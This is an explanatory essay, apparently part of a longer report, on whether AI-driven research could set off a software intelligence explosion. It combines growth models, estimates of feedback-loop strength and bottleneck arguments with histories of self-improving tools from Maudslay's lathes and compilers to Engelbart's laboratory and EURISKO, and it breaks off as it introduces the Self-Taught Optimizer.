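Here A is the level of AI software. One way to measure it is by how much computing power developers need to train a model to a given standard. If they need half as much, A has doubled. The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, E is research effort, and c is a constant. L is the return to effort. If L were 1, twice the effort would produce twice the progress, but at L = 0.6 it produces only 2^0.6, or about 1.5 times as much. B is how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

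Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c E^L A^(−B). If effort stays the same, this rate falls as A rises, so steady growth requires increasing effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have followed this pattern.

Now suppose that AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software gets more research out of the same chips, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E changes the growth rate to

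c A^L A^(−B) = c A^(L − B).

As software improves, research productivity rises in proportion to software quality raised to the power L, and the difficulty of the remaining ideas rises in proportion to software quality raised to the power B. Progress accelerates only if L is greater than B.

With L = 0.6 and B = 0.75, L/B is 0.8 and the exponent is −0.15, so the growth rate has fallen by about 29% by the time the software is ten times better. With the same L and B = 0.5, L/B is 1.2 and the exponent is 0.1, so a tenfold improvement raises the growth rate by about 26%. The table shows both cases, starting from A = 1 and a growth rate of 100% a year, compounded continuously. It also includes a case in which people do the research and their effort never increases.

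| Who does the research | A after 1 year | After 5 years | After 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, constant effort, B = 0.75 | 2.1 | 8 | 15 |
| AI, L/B = 0.8 | 2.5 | 42 | 300 |
| AI, L/B = 1.2 | 2.9 | 1,000 | 10 billion |

In the last case, A becomes infinite after ten years. No real software could do that, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

With L/B = 0.8 the loop is below the threshold, yet after nine years the software is 20 times better than it would be with constant human effort. In the compiler example, where k is below 1, each round adds a fifth of what the previous round added, so the total improvement has a ceiling. In the research model, by contrast, the percentage growth rate falls but the amount added each year still rises, as A^0.85. Growth continues because the researchers do a full year's work every year and ideas never run out, however hard they become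 to find. Showing that AI research is below the threshold therefore rules out an accelerating growth rate, but not a very large improvement.

Whether L/B exceeds 1 for AI software is uncertain. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Eth and Davidson conclude from evidence on past algorithms that the loop could overcome diminishing returns without additional chips. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ho and Whitfill also find some evidence for increasing returns but call it highly uncertain. They think the data and assumptions in this debate are shakier than most people realise.

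The handover itself could also cause a jump in speed, whatever L/B is. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats this initial speed-up separately from the returns to research. If AI systems made research five times faster on the day they took over, progress would be five times faster that day even with L/B at 0.8, but would then gradually slow.

### The parts that do not speed up

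In the models so far, AI does all of the research. Suppose it makes 80% of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 20 + 8 = 28, so it runs about 3.6 times faster. However fast the AI gets, the project will still take at least 20 days, so it can't run more than 5 times faster. This limit comes from the formula that Gwern applied to human overseers, with h = 0.2.

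After the tenfold speed-up, the unchanged part takes up 71% of the remaining time, so making the rest even faster achieves little. Speeding up a larger share of the work achieves more. If AI made 90% of the work ten times faster, the project would take 19 days, compared with 20 days if AI made 80% of the work instant. The work that AI systems still can't do therefore matters more as they improve at everything else.

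The unchanged part could be human judgement, the supply of good data or the training of new models. Eth and Davidson examine two bottlenecks. Training a system from scratch takes months, and improving algorithms often requires experiments that use a lot of computing power. They think AI researchers might find ways around both, while other analysts believe the need for computing power would stop the loop.

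### Computing power as the limit

The 80% example assumes that nothing can make up for the slow part. Researchers who are short of computing power have some room for manoeuvre, because they can choose their experiments more carefully. Economists describe this with a number, ρ, for how easily one input replaces another. If K is computing power and W is research labour, and the two count equally today, the pace of progress is

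(½ K^ρ + ½ W^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is above 0, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. When ρ is below 0, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits the pace however much labour is added. If ρ = −0.2 and today's K and W are both set to 1, then as W grows without limit, W^ρ approaches 0 and the pace approaches (½)^(−5) = 32 times today's level. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a ceiling of about 30 for this value of ρ, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. It also quotes Epoch AI, which argued that if the inputs are complements, software can drive an acceleration only until computing power runs short. Epoch AI added that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly the inputs complement each other.

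A ceiling of 30 would rule out an unlimited explosion, but it would still allow three decades of progress at the present pace to fit into one year. The figure also assumes that chips and labour count equally today. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four to five times a year since 2010, while staff at the leading companies grew two to three times a year between 2023 and 2025. If chips have been growing faster than labour and ρ is −0.2, labour should have become the scarcer input. If the two counted equally when computing power was a millionth of its present level and labour a thousandth, chips would now carry only about a fifth of the weight, and the ceiling on the speed-up from extra labour would be about 3,000. Anyone who relies on the lower figure has to explain why chips and labour happen to be in balance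 now.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well computing power and labour replace each other. In the baseline model, computing power and labour are substitutes. A second model gives the opposite result because it assumes that experiments at the frontier need more computing power as state-of-the-art models grow. The answer therefore depends on what counts as a useful experiment. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the Cunningham paper, which calls these findings inconclusive. It proposes giving teams at AI companies randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

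If small experiments are enough, a fixed stock of chips can test many ideas. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson considers it a crux whether the most important improvements can be found on small models and then carried over to large ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of improvements that depend on size. In their example, capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where T is training computing power and A is the quality of the algorithms. With T = 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. Beyond A = 10, better algorithms would be of no use until researchers had more chips.

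Some evidence suggests that real algorithms behave partly like this. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates algorithmic progress at about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. But developers may have concentrated on methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for different methods, and past data can't show what they would find.

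Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) finds two mistakes in some earlier analyses, with opposite effects on this argument. They used estimates of software progress that were too low, and correcting them makes an explosion look more likely. They also ignored improvements that work best at large scale, and accounting for them makes computing power a more serious bottleneck. Epoch AI adds that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better training data. If so, A may depend on a supply of data that faster thinking alone would not increase.

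### How strong the loop is now

Tom Cunningham works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a September 2026 paper, he and his co-authors, most of them economists, ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power for training. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as the test because people use the phrase so inconsistently. Human labour has to stay constant but doesn't have to be zero, so people could direct the research throughout a self-sustaining acceleration, as long as their part of the work didn't hold back the rest.

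Cunningham and colleagues draw the process as a graph, with an arrow from each input to whatever it helps produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities along a loop to get its strength. For example, if 1% better algorithms made models 2% more capable, and 1% more capable models raised the rate of discovery by 0.3%, the loop would have a strength of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. One weak arrow can make the whole loop weak, and an elasticity of zero breaks it.

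Several loops can run at once, and their strengths add up. In the basic version, better algorithms affect further discoveries directly, by making the remaining ideas harder or easier to find, and indirectly, by making AI systems better researchers. Progress accelerates if these two effects add up to more than 1. In Jones's model the direct effect is 1 − B. If AI does all the research and E rises in proportion to A, the indirect effect is L, so the condition becomes (1 − B) + L > 1, which is equivalent to the earlier threshold, L/B > 1.

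To estimate the loop, the paper rearranges the condition into a product of three numbers, which must exceed 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. The paper assumes that both have tripled each year, so it sets this number at 1.
- The effect of better algorithms on capability is about 6.5. This figure comes from the relationship between training computing power and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.
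- The effect of capability on research effort is almost unknown.

Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, the unknown number has to be at least 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15%.

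Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit to engineers. Anthropic staff later estimated their own speed-up at about fourfold. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is a 9% gain per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4. The loop would then have a bit under 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself; reaching that threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

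That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on numbers that could easily be wrong. One estimate in the paper puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If the other values stayed the same, this would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, which is less than 9%. On the other hand, research may speed up less than engineers' work does. If labour makes up a third of research inputs, as one estimate of its share of training costs suggests, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort by only about 60%. That is 3% a point, well below either threshold.

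An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They also cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is good evidence that researchers value the systems more than they did, but the share may still be small if it started very small.

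The paper offers a second way to estimate the unknown number, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems by a factor of between 0.15 and 0.3. The factor reflects how much a more capable system is worth compared with more copies of the old one. To reach the threshold, running AI systems would have to take up about half of all research spending if the factor is 0.3, and essentially all of it if the factor is 0.15. The factor comes from 2023 data, and AI companies have not published the share. Publishing it would be a simple way to narrow the uncertainty.

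Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. AI systems are likely to speed up some parts of model training more than others, which could produce what the paper calls a "growth spurt". For example, if low-level chip code already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, research can at most double its speed. Or the resources used by two necessary processes may add together, so that the one that isn't improving soon accounts for nearly all of the total, as in the 80% example. The acceleration may also be limited to the narrow skill of improving algorithms.

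More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for chips and data that make AI more capable. This loop can relieve the shortage of computing power that would stop a software-only loop. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to be slower, and much of the money currently comes from investment based on expectations rather than from sales. People still make every decision to buy, build and invest along the way.

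### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by the number of new infections that each infection causes. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar number for AI research:

R = χa/σ.

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, σ is how quickly further progress gets harder, and χ is the fraction of the possible gain that reaches the next system after testing, integration and training. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, and its effect dies away if R is below 1.

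Burtsev notes that this is close to the condition in Cunningham and colleagues. In Jones's model with AI doing the research, a corresponds to L and σ to B, so R equals L/B when no gain is lost. If half the gain is lost, an L/B of 1.2 becomes an R of 0.6. Human direction can raise or lower χ. People who test and adopt the AI system's ideas quickly can keep χ high, while a fully automatic process has a low χ if most of its output fails the tests.

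More money, chips or staff do not change R in the basic version of Burtsev's model. They speed up the improvements and the exhaustion of easy ideas by the same factor, so progress is faster but no closer to being self-sustaining. A company can therefore advance very quickly with R below 1, while one with R slightly above 1 may look ordinary at first. Rapidly rising benchmark scores don't show whether R is above 1 for AI research. Determining that would require measuring whether each improvement contributes more to the next than the previous one did.

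Burtsev also includes the delay before an improvement leads to better research, which has the same role as the delayed neutrons in Fermi's pile. The effect of a small improvement can grow no faster than ln(R) divided by this delay, however much research a company does. With R = 1.2 and a delay of half a year, the limit is about 36% a year. Faster growth would require a higher R or a shorter development cycle.

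Unlike Jones's model, this one can include a limit on what a given approach to AI can achieve. As systems get near the limit, σ rises without bound and R falls below 1, which ends the acceleration. A new approach could move the limit and start another acceleration. Burtsev ran several simulations of this version. In the baseline, AI doesn't help with research and AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure chosen to match expert surveys. With weak feedback, where R never reaches 1, AGI arrives after about 21 years. It takes 13 years when R is above 1 for only a short time, and 4.5 years in the strongest case.

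Nobody has measured the strength of the feedback directly, so Burtsev chose values to illustrate different outcomes, and the resulting years are not forecasts. "AGI" in the simulations is a point halfway to the limit on a single scale of capability. The model is thus built on the assumption that improvement leads to general intelligence, so the results aren't evidence that it does.

The model can also cover several companies that learn from one another. Suppose an improvement worth 1 at either of two laboratories leads to further improvements worth 0.7 at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold of 1. But if both start with an improvement worth 1, each gets 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so together they are above it. An estimate made inside one company, such as the 9% figure for Anthropic, could miss feedback between companies through published papers, shared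 software and researchers who change jobs.

### Whether self-improving systems progress in a straight line

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that self-improving systems have historically improved at a steady rate or leveled off, because other parts of the system become bottlenecks or people react against the change. He pointed out that such systems are everywhere. Better manufacturing robots can make better robots, larger empires can conquer more land, and science produces tools for more science. He argued that physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century, and he expected AI that helps build AI to follow the same pattern.

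Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He thought a graph of world GDP was enough to refute the claim that complex systems can't grow exponentially. Every input the economy needs has either kept up or been replaced, because people deliberately work around bottlenecks. He broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science but blamed human bureaucracies, which he did not expect to hold back a single unified AI. He also argued that some feedback loops are much faster than others, and that our familiarity with slow ones is no reason to expect every loop to be slow.

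World GDP refutes the general claim about straight lines, but it is weak evidence that AI research could accelerate by itself. In Jones's model, if people increase research effort at a steady percentage rate, A eventually grows at L/B times that rate. Growth can therefore be exponential even when L/B is 0.3, as long as someone keeps adding researchers. The world's population and its investment in research have both grown for most of modern history. Chollet's observation about physics fits the same model, since we would expect more physicists to make only the same progress if ideas are getting harder to find. Neither example shows what happens when research itself produces new researchers.

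The shape of the line also depends on the scale. If AI gains the same number of points on the Epoch Capabilities Index every year, a graph of the scores is straight. Cunningham and colleagues treat capability as the exponential of the index, so in their terms the same progress is exponential. The choice of scale doesn't affect their condition for acceleration, because changing the scale changes the two elasticities on either side of capability in opposite directions. Progress on a benchmark can therefore be linear when the feedback loop is strong or exponential when it is weak.

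Chollet also claimed that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster but who could not do new physical experiments. He guessed that progress might be 50 times faster, but that giving today's researchers computers 1,000 times faster would speed it up at most 5 times. His guess of a 50-fold gain from 1,000 times the thinking corresponds to L of about 0.57, since 1,000^0.57 is about 50. With that value, AI research would accelerate if B were 0.5 and slow down if B were 0.75.

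## What earlier tools that improved tools achieved

Nobody has measured the feedback in AI research well. But people have used tools to improve the same kinds of tool for more than two centuries. Surviving records show how large some of the gains were, whether they helped to make the next tool, and what people still had to supply.

### Machine tools

Around 1800 the London engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes that could cut screw threads. In these lathes, a long guide-screw moves the cutting tool along a turning metal rod, so the new thread copies the guide-screw's thread, including its faults. A more accurate lathe needs a more accurate guide-screw, and somebody has to cut that screw on a less accurate lathe.

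In *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws*, Holtzapffel describes how Maudslay got round this. He turned the guide-screw end for end, or used different parts of it in turn. Sometimes he linked two guide-screws so that the tool followed the average of their movements. If two screws have unrelated errors of similar size, averaging them typically makes the error about 30% smaller than that of either screw, because the errors partly cancel. After much work he had a brass screw about seven feet long that was less than a sixteenth of an inch out. To correct the remaining error, he mounted the tool on a lever that slid along a slightly tilted bar. As the guide-screw carried the tool too far, the lever gradually drew it back by the same amount over the whole length.

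A lathe could therefore make a better screw than its own, but only after Maudslay had measured the error and worked out how to cancel it. His friend Barton used a different method, and when each of them made a 15-inch screw, the two screws matched exactly when placed side by side. They seemed perfect until 1810, when someone from another trade, the instrument maker Edward Troughton, examined them with a pair of microscopes and found errors of every kind. Maudslay and Barton, who had not known there was anything left to improve, went back to work and eventually made better screws.

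The Henry Ford's *Maudslay Production Lathe, circa 1800* puts the accuracy of one of Maudslay's early machines at several thousandths of an inch. According to Linda Hall Library's *Joseph Whitworth* (2020), Maudslay could make a flat surface true to a thousandth of an inch, and Whitworth, who trained in his workshop, made surfaces a hundred times flatter. By 1855 Whitworth also had a measuring machine, built around fine screws, that was accurate to a millionth of an inch. If the hundredfold gain in flatness took thirty or forty years, it averaged 12% to 17% a year. This is fast, and much of the gain went back into toolmaking, because a flat surface serves as a standard for making other things flat.

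Later gains came from many industries. Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, traces how American machine tools spread from gunmaking to the making of sewing machines, bicycles and cars. One of the first American bicycles was made in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in 1878, and lathes developed for bicycle wheel hubs later shaped parts for locomotives. Rosenberg thought that economists paid too much attention to dramatic breakthroughs and too little to the cumulative effect of small innovations. The tools became useful for more products as people carried these improvements between industries, but a milling machine could still only cut metal, whichever product the parts were for.

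A better tool could also expose a new bottleneck. Around 1900 Frederick Taylor and Maunsel White heated tungsten steel almost to its melting point, which metalworkers had long believed would ruin it, and got blades that kept cutting when the edge glowed red. ASM International credits these "high-speed steels" with revolutionising the machining industry, but factories could get the full benefit only from machines redesigned with heavier bases.

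Bohn (2005), in *From Art to Science in Manufacturing*, gives figures for what one customer, the Italian gunmaker Beretta, gained from such changes. The figures come from a history of the firm by R. Jaikumar, who counts six changes of manufacturing system after 1800. In the table, "staff" are people who planned, designed or supervised the work, and "line workers" are those who carried it out.

| System | Year at Beretta (elsewhere) | Productivity compared with the system before | Staff and line workers | Share of work spent on rework |
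|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine tools | 1810 (1800) | 4 times | 0 and 40 | 80% |
| Interchangeable parts | 1860 (1830) | 3 times | 20 and 130 | 50% |
| Taylor's scientific management | 1928 (1900) | 3 times | 60 and 240 | 25% |
| Statistical process control | 1950 (1930) | 1.5 times | 100 and 200 | 8% |
| Numerically controlled machines | 1976 (1960) | 3 times | 50 and 50 | 2% |
| Computer-integrated manufacturing | 1987 | 3 times | 20 and 10 | 0.5% |

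The five gains after 1810 multiply to about 120-fold, or 2.7% a year. Elsewhere, these systems appeared 30, 70, 30 and 30 years apart, with no clear trend. The gaps at Beretta shrink from 50 and 68 years to 11, which looks like acceleration, but Beretta adopted most of the systems decades late.

The work of Beretta's employees also changed. In 1810 all 40 of them worked directly on the guns, while by 1987 two-thirds of a much smaller workforce were support staff who did not. Bohn writes that in the most advanced factories of the late twentieth century, people are normally absent from the production area and work on the procedures that the machines follow. People still directed production after machines took over nearly all the manual work, and productivity kept rising.

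### Compilers

IBM released the first Fortran compiler in 1957. Its programmers had to write it in low-level code, but later teams could use one compiler to build the next, which saved them a great deal of work.

The speed of the finished programs improved much less. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years. He assumed that turning on a compiler's optimisations makes a typical program about four times faster, and that this gain took 36 years of compiler research. That is about 4% a year. Proebsting was partly joking, since he picked the numbers to resemble Moore's law, often quoted as a doubling of computer speed every 18 months.

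In *On Proebsting's Law*, Scott (2001) ran the experiment Proebsting had suggested. He compiled a standard set of benchmark programs with optimisation turned off and compared their speed with the manufacturer's best published results for a nearly identical machine. Optimisation made ordinary programs 3.3 times faster on average and scientific programs 8.1 times faster. Scott calculates that these gains, spread over the 45 years since 1955, amount to 2.8% and 4.9% a year, compared with 60% a year for hardware.

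The test probably understates the progress a little, because the compiler Scott used for the ordinary programs still made some improvements with optimisation turned off. *moores law of code optimization* (2015) reports another objection, that some optimisations are eventually built into the hardware and their gains are then counted as hardware progress. Neither could plausibly explain the gap between 3% or 5% and 60%.

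*On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's paper, compares two versions of the LLVM compiler, 2.7 from 2010 and 11 from 2020, by using each to compile a graphics library. The newer version mostly produced code that ran 10% to 20% faster, but it took more than twice as long to compile with full optimisation. A 15% gain in ten and a half years corresponds to a doubling of speed about every 52 years. The author calls the test unscientific, and the library was already carefully tuned by hand, which leaves a compiler less to improve.

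Newer versions of LLVM produce slightly faster programs but take longer to compile them. This matters for the feedback loop because LLVM's developers compile LLVM repeatedly while they work on it. If LLVM behaves like the graphics library, a newer version compiled with itself runs somewhat faster but has more than twice as much work to do, so each build takes longer.

Compilers also saved programmers time, which was probably worth more than the gains in program speed. Proebsting himself suggested that language researchers should concentrate on programmers' productivity. Scott quotes Bill Pugh's related argument that optimisation is valuable partly because it lets people use convenient high-level languages without making their programs too slow. Programmers could use the time they saved to improve compilers, but they still had to invent the optimisations.

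### Chip-design software and automatic differentiation

A modern processor has billions of transistors, far too many for anyone to draw by hand. Engineers use a specialised language to describe what a circuit should do. Software then chooses the logic gates, places them on the chip, routes the wires between them and checks the timing. This software runs on processors that its earlier versions helped to design, so a faster chip speeds up design work on the next one.

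But the next chip is usually more complex. If the software runs twice as fast but has to place twice as many transistors, the job takes at least as long as before. Scott's figure of 60% a year for hardware is by far the fastest sustained growth among these cases, but it is hard to say how much of it is due to design software. Much of it came from manufacturers learning to make smaller transistors. People also decided what each chip was for and how to organise it, although AI systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve have begun to contribute to circuit design.

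Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, applies Rosenberg's account of machine tools to computing. He emphasises the pool of knowledge that builds up when competing suppliers learn from their customers, and notes that in some parts of the industry the main customers are technologists. Chip-design software fits this description, since its users are engineers who can say exactly where it fails.

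Automatic differentiation also removed work, in this case deriving gradients by hand and coding them. Training a neural network requires the gradient, which is how fast the network's error changes as each weight changes. Suppose the network computes wx, where w is the weight and x the input, and the error is (wx − t)², where t is the right answer. The gradient is 2(wx − t)x. For a network with many layers, someone had to derive a much longer formula and turn it into code, and do it again for each new kind of network. An automatic differentiation program breaks the calculation into simple operations with known derivatives and combines them by the chain rule, so the researcher only has to write the network itself.

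Eric Drexler argues in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that automatic differentiation opened deep learning to many more people once Theano and later software libraries handled the derivations. He does not quantify the gain, and he names large datasets and graphics processors as the other causes of the deep learning boom. People usually date the boom from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network whose developers wrote their own code for graphics processors. Automatic differentiation therefore probably did more to spread deep learning than to start it.

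The benefit returned to AI research because researchers used the tool to try more designs, some of which led to better AI systems. But the tool did not suggest any designs, and it could remove the work of deriving gradients only once. Drexler thinks AI research now has many such tools, each clearing a different bottleneck, and that their combined effect already amounts to a kind of recursive improvement, coordinated by people. He agrees that clearing any one bottleneck brings only incremental change.

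### Engelbart's plan

Machine tools and compilers improved one another without anyone planning it. Doug Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted to plan this kind of improvement. In a 1962 report, he proposed a laboratory that would build computer tools to make people better at solving hard problems. The researchers would also be solving a hard problem, so they could use each tool as soon as it worked. Engelbart called this feature "regenerative".

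He recommended starting with computer programmers. Their material has an exact form that a computer can handle, and they can test a program by asking, "Does it actually work?" Better programming tools would also help the researchers write the next tools. He suggested giving four to six people a free hand and telling them to get good at whatever kind of programming their own research required. They should build quick, rough improvements first to help with the harder ones. If no gains were obvious after a year or so, they could bring in more careful scientific methods.

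According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, this plan led in the mid-1960s to a system called NLS, which combined the mouse, windows, linked documents and software for working in groups. In 1968 the team showed the public a mouse, videoconferencing and early forms of email and the web, as the economist Robin Hanson recalls in *Friendly Teams*.

The laboratory was unusually good at predicting which tools would matter, but it did not pull steadily ahead of everyone else, as a strong internal feedback loop would have allowed it to. Its funding shrank in the 1970s, some of its members left for Xerox's research centre, and other organisations turned its ideas into the computers that most people use.

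Engelbart was not trying to remove people from the loop. In a passage published by the Doug Engelbart Institute, he says that neither a shovel nor a bulldozer automates digging. Both extend what a person can dig, and the bulldozer, being more powerful, takes more training to use well. His loop could run only as fast as people could learn the new tools and think of further ones.

### UberTool and the mouse

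Hanson used Engelbart's laboratory as a test case in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. Their book of the debate begins with Hanson's definition of tools that "aid" one another. One type of tool aids another if people use it when they improve the other. If A aids B, B aids C, and C aids A, the tools form a cycle. Hanson wrote that such cycles contribute to progress and growth.

Hanson then imagined a company called UberTool that planned to have a set of tools rapidly improve one another until the company could more or less take over the world, and he asked whether it would ever be reasonable to believe such a plan. Engelbart seemed to have had everything UberTool would need, including a skilled team and an early, detailed understanding of a very powerful technology. Hanson thought Engelbart did not take over the world because a good tool depends on thousands of small insights as well as a few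 key ones. The small insights usually accumulate among many builders and users, so no single team can get far ahead.

Yudkowsky attributed this outcome to the limits of the mouse. He argued that a computer might give its user a 10% advantage at some problems, a few of which involve building computers, but most of the work would remain, and a mouse can't design a better mouse. In terms of the compiler example, k was below 1. He wrote that the outcome might have been very different if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

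Hanson found a gain of only 10% hard to believe for an office worker with modern computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only the gain people could reinvest in making better tools, and that most office work does not count. A spreadsheet program that made accountants three times as productive would do little to improve the next one unless the people who write such programs also benefited, or the accountants' employers paid for more research.

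Both explanations fit Engelbart's laboratory, but they have different implications for AI. Yudkowsky's implies that a loop becomes much stronger when the tool itself can invent. Hanson holds that invention consists largely of small contributions from many people in many situations. AI systems could supply some of these in great numbers, as the agents that wrote Carlini's C compiler did. But Carlini could give those agents tests to work from, while the small insights Hanson had in mind often come from people who use a tool for a job its designers didn't foresee.

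Later events have supported Hanson on one point, that improvements would spread between AI projects. Yudkowsky expected an improvement to stay inside one project because each was built so differently. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the two men's predictions, points out that most projects now use similar neural networks, so a better design helps with speech, images and text. This makes it harder for one company to gain a lead as UberTool hoped to, but it could strengthen the loop across the whole field.

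Tim Tyler, a programmer, replied in the comments that Yudkowsky was looking at too small a part of the system. Computers help people build better editors, which help people write the software for better computers, so people and machines together build the next generation of both. Tyler had worked on refactoring tools, which reorganise code without changing what it does. In his experience, the ability of machines to modify programs had grown over decades through thousands or even millions of tiny steps, with no sign of a sudden jump.

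Another reader replied that machines were not writing the code for those steps, and that the improvement would look different if they wrote it faster than people. This is a good objection, because the gradual pace Tyler accurately described was the pace of people writing refactoring tools.

### EURISKO

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program designed to improve the way it improved itself. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some applied to the problem at hand, some suggested new heuristics, and some could change any heuristic in the program, including themselves. For example, EURISKO started with a rule to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes.

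Random changes to a computer program usually break it. According to Lenat, most of the conceptual effort went into finding a way to write heuristics that could alter one another and still work. A person therefore came up with the method that made self-modification possible.

EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller, in which players design fleets of spaceships and fight with them. The program became champion without having fought a human opponent before. Lenat also applied it to the design of computer chips. But he helped the program prune its heuristics, and he credited the Traveller win about 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO.

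After a while EURISKO stopped finding useful improvements, and Lenat could not get it to find more. He concluded that it had too little knowledge. Hanson summarises the lesson as "architecture is overrated", meaning that AI programs learned slowly because they had so little knowledge to build on, and that people should first write down a great deal of it by hand. Lenat spent the following decades doing this in a project called Cyc.

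Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the useless possibilities when searching for a solution. EURISKO changed itself either blindly or by following simple rules, so each improvement led to too few others. He expected almost nothing from Cyc, because he regarded its entries as little more than words in a structure.

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that the project has accumulated about 25 million statements and still has customers, but that modern AI systems don't need it. This counts more against Lenat's remedy than against his diagnosis that EURISKO knew too little. Language models became useful after training on enormous amounts of text, which is at least consistent with that diagnosis. The two diagnoses may also overlap, since knowing a lot about a subject is one way to skip useless possibilities.

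It is also unclear how much EURISKO achieved. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) says that Lenat had never released the source code, that his introductory paper did not make clear how the program's main loop worked, and that nobody seemed to have reproduced his results. The post asks whether EURISKO was another Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. The tournament win is fairly good evidence that the fleets were strong, because other players had to fight them, but much weaker evidence of the program's ability, because Lenat helped choose what it kept.

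### Who did the inventing

Feedback loops among tools are common, and most have been slow. Compilers and Beretta's factory systems brought gains of a few per cent a year. Loops that faded after one or two rounds have mostly left no record, so the typical loop was probably weaker than these. Computer hardware improved much faster, but with growing amounts of money and research effort from outside the loop. Someone who expects a new tool-building tool to cause an explosion should have to explain why it would differ from nearly all the earlier ones.

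The best available explanation is that people did the inventing in the earlier cases. Maudslay thought of the lever that corrected his screw, and compiler engineers thought of the optimisations. Better tools made these people more productive but did not add more inventors. The past rates therefore show how quickly people improve tools when they have better tools to work with. If a tool can do the inventing, improving it also increases the supply of inventors, as in the version of Jones's model where AI does the research. None of these histories includes a long period in which tools improved through that feedback loop.

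EURISKO comes closest to improving itself, and it stalled even with its author's help, which is some evidence for the sceptics. But it was a single program running on the computers of the early 1980s, with very little knowledge by present standards. Its failure shows that letting a program rewrite its own rules is not enough to keep it improving, but it doesn't show whether a program that knows much more would also stall.

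## Experiments in which AI systems rewrite their own tools

EURISKO began with rules of thumb that Lenat had written by hand. Newer experiments start with a language model already trained on a great deal of code. In most of them, the model rewrites only its scaffold, and its weights stay the same. A few recent ones also train a model.

In September 2026, researchers in China proposed a five-level scale that helps to compare these systems. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes their paper, which is about "the last AI built by humans", a system that could create its own successors. According to *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which describes a system for learning robot skills, the levels run from carrying out improvements to improving the process of improvement itself. Systems at higher levels do more of the work of finding their own weaknesses and deciding what to do about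 them. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* places its system on the first three levels and does not claim the fifth. Because a level describes which parts of the work a system does, a system at a high level may still improve very little.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program they call an improver. It takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a program, it can work on its own code:

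1. The current improver asks the model for new versions of the improver.
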